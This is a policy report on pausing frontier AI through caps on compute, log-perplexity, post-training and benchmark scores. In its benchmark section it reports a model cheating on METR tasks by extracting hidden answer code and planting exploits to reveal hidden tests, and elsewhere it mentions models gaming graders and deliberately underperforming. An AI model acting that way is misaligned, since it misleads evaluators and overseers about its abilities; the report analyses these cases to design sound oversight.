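The number of human experts matters less if AI systems can do the work. By November 2026, AI had made what OpenAI called "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent pretrained models. A hold that sets many copies of an AI to work on safety would also multiply the researchers able to find forbidden shortcuts, sometimes by accident. A copy studying how a model develops an unwanted behavior during training may well discover how to train it with less data. Someone would have to monitor what the copies work on as well as how much compute they use.

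MIRI does not intend its treaty to support that kind of hold. Scher and colleagues call it "an irresponsible gamble" to count on automating alignment research, and they want to stop before AI can automate AI research at all. A supporter of a short hold could adopt their cap without the full research ban. Over six months, the effective compute of a capped run would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the slow rate and 7.7 at the fast one. Neither rate would let a new model catch up if the cap started a hundred times below the frontier. But Barnett thinks governments would probably need at least some limits on research for a restraint that lasts more than a few months.

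### What a compute count leaves out

Even with no further progress in algorithms, training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. According to the joint post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and more pretraining reliably produced a better model. Later training stages now matter much more. OpenAI's o1, which the writers believe came from GPT-4o plus extra training in reasoning, scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions where GPT-4o had scored 48%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and using the same amount for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

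Regulators don't count some of the relevant compute. In distillation, they typically count the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Developers also use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data and for reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft covers post-training, which closes part of this gap, but a teacher generating training data for a student is only running inference, so that compute doesn't count toward the student's limit. In a hold, every capped model could have a frontier model as its teacher.

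*Beyond Training* cites four ways to get frontier ability from a model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and running a model for longer on each problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk keeps changing.

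The joint post defends compute thresholds as a way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Frontier abilities will probably keep appearing first in the models with the most compute, so a threshold can still identify those models. A capability hold is a more demanding use of compute limits, because it relies on the cap to keep capability from rising.

### Log-perplexity

The alternative is to cap the result of pretraining, measured by log-perplexity (also called cross-entropy loss). Suppose the next three tokens of an unseen text are "sat", "on" and "the", and the model, predicting each in turn, gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. Perplexity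 is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, so here the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.15 equally likely tokens.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published log-perplexity scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using log-perplexity to set common limits on AI development. He regards pretraining as the source of a model's general intelligence, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways of drawing it out. Assuming his scores use natural logarithms, the last column below converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct next token.

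| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known | about 50% |

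Small differences in the score add up over a long text. A model that scores 0.70 assigns a correct 100-token passage about 400 times the probability that a model scoring 0.76 does.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. A hold of this kind would end when researchers reached the safety milestone, however long that took. He thinks this is urgent because AI could make a rush of discoveries in pretraining as soon as 2027, like its recent ones in mathematics, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would advance fast enough for developers to make full use of those discoveries safely.

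*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and urged the industry to agree on common limits. OpenAI's statement on superintelligence describes perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ". The company wants to use it alongside other evaluations, and wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

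### How a loss cap catches efficiency gains

A standard formula, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* takes as its starting point, relates a model's loss *L* to its number of weights *N* and training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because no one can foresee every word. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it reads more data. The study represents better algorithms as growth in *N* and *D*, with each weight and each token counting for more than before.

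Suppose *E* is 0.50, the other two terms are 0.15 each, and both exponents are one third. These numbers are invented, but the exponents are close to measured ones. The loss is then 0.80. If efficiency triples, with the gain split evenly between weights and data, the same number of operations lowers the loss to 0.75. If efficiency rises sixtyfold, the loss falls to 0.65. Measured compute would be 10²⁴ FLOP in all three cases. Under a loss cap of 0.80, the developer would have to stop the improved runs early or make them smaller, whether the gain came from a new algorithm or from better data. Developers can measure loss throughout a run, so they can stop at the cap before the model is finished.

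A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, made the same comparison. He was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the speed-up in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

The coalition could use both caps together, enforcing a compute limit by counting chips and using prediction loss to decide where to set it. Suppose a monitored run at 10²⁴ FLOP reached a loss of 0.75, when the same compute had reached 0.80 a year earlier. In this example, that would mean efficiency had tripled, and the coalition should cut the compute cap to a third.

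A loss cap also lets developers turn efficiency gains into research labor. After a 64-fold gain, the model in the example could reach 0.80 with an eighth of the weights and an eighth of the data. Since the compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights, the same chips could run about eight times as many copies. Each copy would predict text as well as before, though it might not do everything else as well. A fixed list of weights would rule out this increase in copies.

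### Whose text, and whose tokens?

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI took its scores from a fixed snapshot of its own company code. A model's skill at predicting one company's software is a narrow basis for an industry limit, even though code is important to AI research. Rivals cannot check the scores unless OpenAI shares the code, but if OpenAI published it, later models could train on it and score artificially well. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve, which falls steeply in 2026, is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

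A binding cap would give some developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are. They could leave code out of pretraining so that the model scores badly on the test, then teach it to program afterwards. They could also multiply the model's raw outputs by a constant, which makes it overconfident and raises its loss, then remove the constant after the inspection. Inspectors could undo the second trick by retuning the constant themselves. To prevent the first, an independent body would need to keep secret test sets on many subjects and refresh them with new text.

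Another problem is that the average loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the earlier example, the total loss was 2.30 over three tokens, an average of 0.77. A tokenizer that cut the same words into two tokens would give an average of 1.15, even if the model gave the text the same probability. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

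Microsoft has shown that comparison between companies is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819, which it described as in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. For other developers, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. This measure doesn't depend on the tokenizer, because the three words in the example total 3.32 bits however they are split. The result still depends on the choice of text, and Suleyman acknowledged that the industry would need other test sets.

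### Setting the first limit

The unknown floor, *E*, makes it hard to choose a number. If *E* were 0.50, as in the example, going from 0.80 to 0.75 would take three times the effective compute, and going from 0.60 to 0.55 would take 64 times. Pachocki acknowledges that near the floor, smaller gains on the measure will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Negotiators who allowed a further drop of 0.02 could not be sure how much capability they were allowing.

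They also could not be sure which abilities would come with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance, and he argues that this is a reason to track the measure, because a falling loss is a sign that something new may be coming. Mowshowitz asks how much of the jump in mathematics, if any, came from lower loss, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate.

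The largest gap in these limits is that they don't cover what happens after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning made models drastically more capable without reducing their perplexity, and OpenAI's models became much more capable over several years at nearly constant loss. He proposes combining log-perplexity with other measurements but does not specify which ones.

He also names no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the plan leaves open how to measure the safety milestone and who would verify it. A common limit would also affect companies unequally. With a limit of 0.70, for instance, Microsoft, starting from 0.819, could continue pretraining for some time after OpenAI had stopped, so the hold would keep the frontier still while competitors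 caught up.

Apart from Microsoft's, the most favorable responses came from outside the companies. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped that other developers would publish their scores. Anthropic had not published its scores. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but has not named a specific measure. He adds that securities rules may limit what it can publish until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

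## Limits on post-training

A cap on pretraining still lets developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text, and much of the progress between 2023 and 2025 came from this later stage, called post-training. A hold could cap post-training too. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was a partial version of such a cap. A lasting cap would need a definition of post-training that developers cannot easily get around, and it would have to leave some way to correct a model that misbehaves.

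### What counts as post-training

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers. Only the data differ from pretraining; the arithmetic is the same. A cap on fine-tuning alone would be easy to evade, because a developer could mix the same examples into the last part of pretraining. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki concedes in his essay on log-perplexity that algorithmic progress can blur the distinction between training phases. MIRI's draft treaty avoids the problem by counting all further training of pre-treaty models as post-training.

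Reinforcement learning needs a grader to score the model's attempts. If the task is to fix a faulty program, the grader can run the program's tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. According to the joint post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 training steps. Where no automatic test exists, a separate reward model can do the grading. OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier". A cap would therefore also have to cover improvements to the grader.

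In the most informative form of distillation, the student model is trained on the teacher model's logits, the raw scores the teacher gives to every possible next token. The student therefore learns which other tokens the teacher scored highly at each point in the text, as well as the token that appears there. Meta trained its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models this way, with a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher. The teacher runs inference, which a cap on training would not cover.

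Generated training data raises the same problem. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text that GPT-4o wrote, and generating that text used about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute budget. The makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to write whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading criteria.

In post-training, running a model can take much more computation than training it. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical trillion-weight model wants 100,000 excellent solutions to hard programming problems, each 10,000 tokens long, and only one attempt in a hundred is worth keeping. Generating the attempts takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training on the billion tokens worth keeping takes 6 × 10²¹, a thirty-third as much. MIRI's draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, so this project would use 6% of the limit if inspectors counted only the training, and more than twice the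 limit if they counted the attempts as well.

Counting the compute used to generate training data as well as the compute used to train on it is difficult, because generating the data looks like ordinary use. When a coding agent repairs a customer's program and runs the tests, it leaves a record of an attempt and a result, which is what reinforcement learning needs. The job becomes data generation only if someone later trains on the record, so an inspector watching the chips that day cannot classify it. The practical time to apply the rule is when data enter training. A developer would have to log the origin of all its training data and the compute used to produce it. The EU's AI Act already counts synthetic data generation as training compute, although President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not.

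### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's figures suggest that a model can improve a lot while barely getting better at predicting text. Pachocki's essay puts the log-perplexity of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 0.91. Mowshowitz saw little difference in the essay's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

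In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the slower rate, a fall from 0.91 would have put GPT-5.2 at about 0.85. Its actual score may be closer to GPT-4's, because the slow part of the line also includes the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

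METR's time horizons rose steeply over the same years. The January 2026 table in *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about 61 times as long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded values from METR's chart in April, which put GPT-5 at 3 hours and imply about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. This report's table uses Lee's values. Its log-perplexity column applies the slower rate of decline to each release date, so only the GPT-4 figure is OpenAI's own.

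| Model | Release | Estimated log-perplexity | Time horizon | Multiple of GPT-4's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 4 minutes | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.87 | 40 minutes | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.86 | 3 hours | 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.85 | about 6 hours | 90 |

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 correctly answered 92.4% of the graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4o had scored 48%. GPT-5.2 also solved every problem in the 2025 AIME and 40.3% of those in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems.

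The tokenizer changed as well as post-training, so the estimate may understate progress in pretraining. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000, and a larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer tokens. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, and OpenAI had not already corrected for this, GPT-4 would score 0.96 on the new count, and the estimated fall to GPT-5.2 would be about 0.11 instead of 0.06.

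Log-perplexity does not reflect a model's size either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. If better algorithms let OpenAI match GPT-4's log-perplexity with a smaller model, that model would cost less to run but score the same. A cheaper model can generate longer reasoning and make more attempts during reinforcement learning, so some apparent gains from post-training may have begun in pretraining.

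Newer models also use more computation on each answer and work with better tools. The joint post's figures for o1 combine the effects of extra training and longer thinking, and OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without. These gains are hard to separate from post-training, because reinforcement learning is a large part of how models learn to use long thinking and tools well.

Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Reinforcement learning with automatic graders gives models practice at this kind of task, so their time horizons probably rose faster than their ability at messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

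A 61-fold rise is almost six doublings. If all the other factors explain half of those doublings, post-training alone would have taken the horizon from 3.5 minutes to about 27 minutes. A hold that froze only pretraining, at GPT-4's level in March 2023, would have permitted that gain and most of the gain from tools and longer thinking. By late 2025, the best AI would probably have been an agent somewhat weaker than GPT-5.2 but far more capable than the original GPT-4.

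The same hold would have prevented the steep fall in log-perplexity in 2026, which came with the breakthroughs in mathematics and hacking. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Pachocki also attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute. If they are right, post-training sustained OpenAI's progress during an unintended gap in pretraining, and a pretraining hold would have prolonged that gap.

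### How far training can go on a frozen base

Developers turned to post-training partly because it was cheap. Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers in an article on GPT-5's training compute. GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With newer post-training methods, the same $2 million could match that model's overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining. Under a pretraining cap, such a discovery could be worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining.

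The joint post estimated that developers were increasing the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up in about four to seven months. After that, it can grow only about as fast as a company's supply of chips, so the easiest increases are probably over. A hold on pretraining would make some of them possible again, because developers could use the chips reserved for the next big run for reinforcement learning instead.

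How much post-training can improve a frozen base model depends on what it does to the model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, shares Pachocki's view that post-training mainly gives the model access to what it already learned in pretraining. If so, gains should flatten out once post-training has made that learning accessible.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the base model's ability. The method uses the difference between better and worse attempts, so a model learns almost nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. A model that succeeds 10% of the time and makes 16 attempts at each task will succeed at least once on 81% of tasks. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, that share falls to 1.6%. A stronger base model improves those odds, but so does practice on easier tasks, and a developer can move to harder ones as the model improves. Long tasks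 slow this process because an attempt that takes 100,000 tokens may yield only one grade.

No single test can show how far post-training can improve a model. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's score on the 2025 AIME, a math competition, rose from 94% to 100%, while its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, rose from 17.6% to 52.9%. A regulator who watched only the AIME would have thought that progress was nearly over. The two models may differ in more than their post-training, so post-training may not account for all of these gains.

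### Compute, skills or approval

A limit on total compute is the easiest to check, provided it counts the compute used to generate data. The limit has to be low. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took a fifth of its base model's pretraining compute, but o1's extra training took so little that even a 10% cap would probably have allowed it. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP is less than a thousandth of the trillion-weight model's pretraining compute, so it should rule out a change on that scale unless post-training becomes far more efficient.

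A ban on reinforcement learning for named skills, such as hacking or AI research, would leave more room for alignment work. Inspectors could check it by reading the practice tasks and the grading code, without guessing the developer's intentions. But skills overlap, so a model that practices finding bugs in its own programs also learns to find them in other people's, and one that learns to run long software projects gets better at AI research even if no task mentions AI. Pachocki attributes the new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics to progress in pretraining, so a ban on targeted practice would not have prevented them. The ban would also keep the copies from getting better at the safety research that the hold exists to produce.

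If inspectors approved each run, they could weigh its purpose, data and size together. MIRI's draft requires written approval only above 10²² FLOP, and the training step in the programming example would fall below that. With a lower threshold, a great many runs would need approval, because developers adjust the data and graders repeatedly before settling on a version. As the AI Futures Project points out, inspectors would also know less about the work than the company does, making it even harder to separate safety research from capability research. It may be more practical to let developers experiment freely on copies in a monitored cluster, within a compute limit, and require approval only to replace the model in use with a retrained one.

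### When a repair makes the model better

Like a fixed-weights rule, a full ban on post-training would freeze a model's faults along with its abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late 2026, is a recent example. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes it as highly intelligent and very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but says it struggles to work out what its user wanted. Sam Altman wrote at the release that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models nice to work with, and would prioritize this in upcoming models. If a hold had begun then with a ban on all post-training, many copies of Astra might have spent the hold producing safety research that looked better than it was.

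An exemption for safety training would permit the repair, but it would probably make Astra more capable too. A model that stops gaming its grader has to solve the task. One that learns to admit uncertainty makes fewer mistakes, and one that follows instructions closely needs less supervision, so one person can direct more copies. Some of these gains are the purpose of the hold, but the same carefulness would also help a copy break into a network. A developer could truthfully describe every training run as safety work while the model's dangerous skills improved along with its useful ones.

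The AI Futures Project would limit this by starting with a small share of compute. Companies would at first have to devote about 5% of their compute to safety research and publish the code and results by default. A share that small would be tolerable even if all of it went to capability work. If the research advanced safety without advancing capability much, regulators could raise the share to about 25%. In its modeling, the group assumes that the 25% would advance capability as much as an extra 5% used directly for capability research.

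These shares suit the group's aim of slowing AI down, but they are too large for a hold. Transformer reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, so five percent would have been about 25,000. It also cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in 90 to 100 days. If the five percent were all H100s, which You considers about three times as good as A100s, OpenAI could have used them to repeat GPT-4's training about eleven times a year. A hold would need a much smaller budget, set in FLOP for each model.

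The AI Futures Project expects publication to discourage capability research, because a company would pay for the compute while its competitors shared the benefit. In a hold, however, a published shortcut would make every developer's models more capable at once. The group's alternative fits a hold better. Auditors would check that the work was safety research, estimate how much the company could gain by building the findings into its frontier models, and adjust the budget to match.

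Tests before and after each repair could catch a gain in capability that the auditors had not foreseen. A developer would save the weights, test the model on hacking, AI research and other dangerous skills, carry out the safety training, and test again. If the scores had risen by more than an agreed margin, the developer would go back to the saved weights. The developer has to compare each repaired model with the model as it stood when the hold began. If each repair were allowed to lengthen the previous version's time horizon by 2%, 50 repairs could make it 2.7 times as long.

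The tests would have to be more precise than current ones. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, wide enough for a doubling to go unnoticed. Giving both versions the same tasks would remove some of the noise, but it wouldn't reveal skill that a model is hiding. If safety training stops a model from deliberately underperforming, its scores will jump although it has learned nothing new, and the rule would require the developer to restore the dishonest version. To avoid this, testers could first fine-tune a throwaway copy on the skill being tested, as the AI Futures Project suggests for AI research, and use that copy's score as the baseline.

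The group's bans on buying AI-generated data and on training with customers' conversations would close off two sources of generated data. They don't cover the records of AI copies doing safety research inside the company, which a hold would produce in the largest numbers. In a year, the 38,000 copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would write three times as much text as the model originally learned from. Many of these records would show an attempt and a clear result. A ban would have to cover them too. Auditors would also need to trace training data to its source, because a company could publish its models' work online and later collect it as public text.

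A complete ban on training on customer conversations and research logs would make it harder to fix a model's misbehavior, since developers learn about it from these records. A limited exception might be enough. A thousand recorded failures of 5,000 tokens each would total five million tokens, 1/200 of the data in the programming example. Auditors could read them all, with some help from AI, before the developer trained on them.

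## Benchmark ceilings

To show that a safety repair has not made a model more capable, a developer has to test the model before and after. A benchmark ceiling makes the score on such a test the legal limit. No developer may build or run a model that scores above a stated value on a named benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) or on an index that combines several. Below that value, developers can train as they like.

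The main advantage of a benchmark ceiling is that it covers any gain that raises the score, so it needs no separate clauses for better data, new training methods or stronger teacher models. Researchers could also retrain a model to stop it from lying, as long as its score stays under the ceiling. Governments could publish the limit in a single line, and any tester with access to the model could check whether it complies.

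The ceiling would have to cover models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's November 2026 model that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. A rule that applied only to released models would miss stronger ones used only inside the company.

### One score from 59 tests

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability. Ho and colleagues point out that bad and terrible models both score 0%, while good and excellent models both score 100%. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with index scores for 264 models.

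The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

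| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI's software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the known scores. A benchmark is rated as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum. Other models get a 90% interval as well as a score. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

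Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, and some DeepMind safety researchers helped write it, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code. Still, a regulator that used the ECI to decide which models are legal would probably want the index's funding to be independent of the companies whose models it measures.

The AI Futures Project would use an index like this mainly to adjust other limits. In its example, companies must use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Government or third-party testers would measure the companies' internal models with something like the ECI, perhaps weighted towards risky skills such as AI research. Some of the benchmarks would be private, which makes the index harder to game. If capability rose too fast, the regulator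 would raise the minimum shares. A measurement error would lead to badly chosen shares, which the regulator could correct later. Under a ceiling, the same error could make a safe model illegal or a dangerous one legal.

### What a ceiling of 155 would have allowed

Suppose governments had set a ceiling on the ECI at the level of a recent OpenAI model. The time horizons below are Lee's rounded values from METR's chart.

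| Ceiling | Model at about that level | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| 150 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |

A ceiling of 155 would have left GPT-5.2 in use but ruled out 43 of the 242 models ranked on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. The most capable of these is probably Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

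Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 19-point difference would normally take 16 months to cover, but developers covered it in 11. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, the ceiling would have prevented almost four doublings, from 6 hours to more than 80, though METR's tasks are too short to confirm this. The ceiling would also have ruled out work that Anthropic describes in its release announcement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before release the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

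These figures make a ceiling look precise. In practice, a model's score also depends on choices that the tester makes.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, published two sets of scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using two harnesses (also called scaffolds).

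| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed for its models. Astra scored higher with the adapter, and on the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter than in the Standard harness.

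A 60% ceiling would have allowed Astra in the Standard harness at every effort level except the maximum and ruled it out in the adapter at every level, though the weights were the same. Results from the two harnesses are also easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% from the adapter spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness as if both came from the same test, a comparison that TNW's own launch coverage had made.

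Smaller differences in setup also affect scores. Epoch AI ran one test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, but others had reported different scores for the same model. It attributes this to settings such as the wording of the prompt, which testers often do not report.

A rule could fix the harness, effort level and budget in advance. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies. But under such a rule, a company could build a better memory system for the copies doing its research without changing the official score. A rule could instead require testing each model in the best setup anyone has found. Epoch AI does something similar for the ECI, taking a model's highest score on each benchmark across the settings tested. A better harness could then push a legal model over the ceiling without any retraining. This would be awkward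 for the developer, but it seems right for a hold, since the copies would be able to do more.

### Cheating and refusals

Even with a fixed setup, testers have to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

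| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Sol would have been legal under a 24-hour ceiling by the standard method but illegal by the other two.

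Counting cheating as failure makes sense when companies want high scores, but under a ceiling they want low ones. A model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly will score lower than it should. A developer near the ceiling would therefore have a reason to leave the cheating in, although a model that cheats is a poor choice for safety research. The rule could require testers to block the exploit and rerun every task on which a model cheats, but that would take time, and the model might find another exploit.

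Refusals cause a similar problem. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines a question for safety reasons, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. It ranked at or near the top of several benchmarks when testers counted the older model's answers, and noticeably lower when they counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately. A company could stay under a ceiling by training its model to refuse, without removing the underlying ability. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable with strict safeguards and Mythos with looser ones. Testers would have to examine the version with the fewest safeguards, and OpenAI gave METR such a version of Sol.

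Outsiders could not easily check all this. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty would need testers who could publicly report a breach without the company's permission.

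### When tests run out

Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, but by June Fable 5 had reached 88%. In September, 14 months after the launch, Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100%.

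The test also changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected version in June, after Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the original Tier 4 problems. A model that answered every problem correctly might have scored only about 60% on the original, so a 65% ceiling would not have stopped any model. Epoch AI adjusts for these errors when it calculates the ECI, raising the first 5% to about 8%.

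Saturation matters less if a hold starts early. A ceiling of 30% on Tier 4, set in 2025, could have lasted for years, because no one would have been allowed to build the models that saturated the test. A hold starting at late-2026 capability could not use Tier 4, since Fable 5.2 and a far more capable successor could both score 100%. It would need new tests before it began, and Tier 4 shows how hard it is to write very difficult problems without mistakes.

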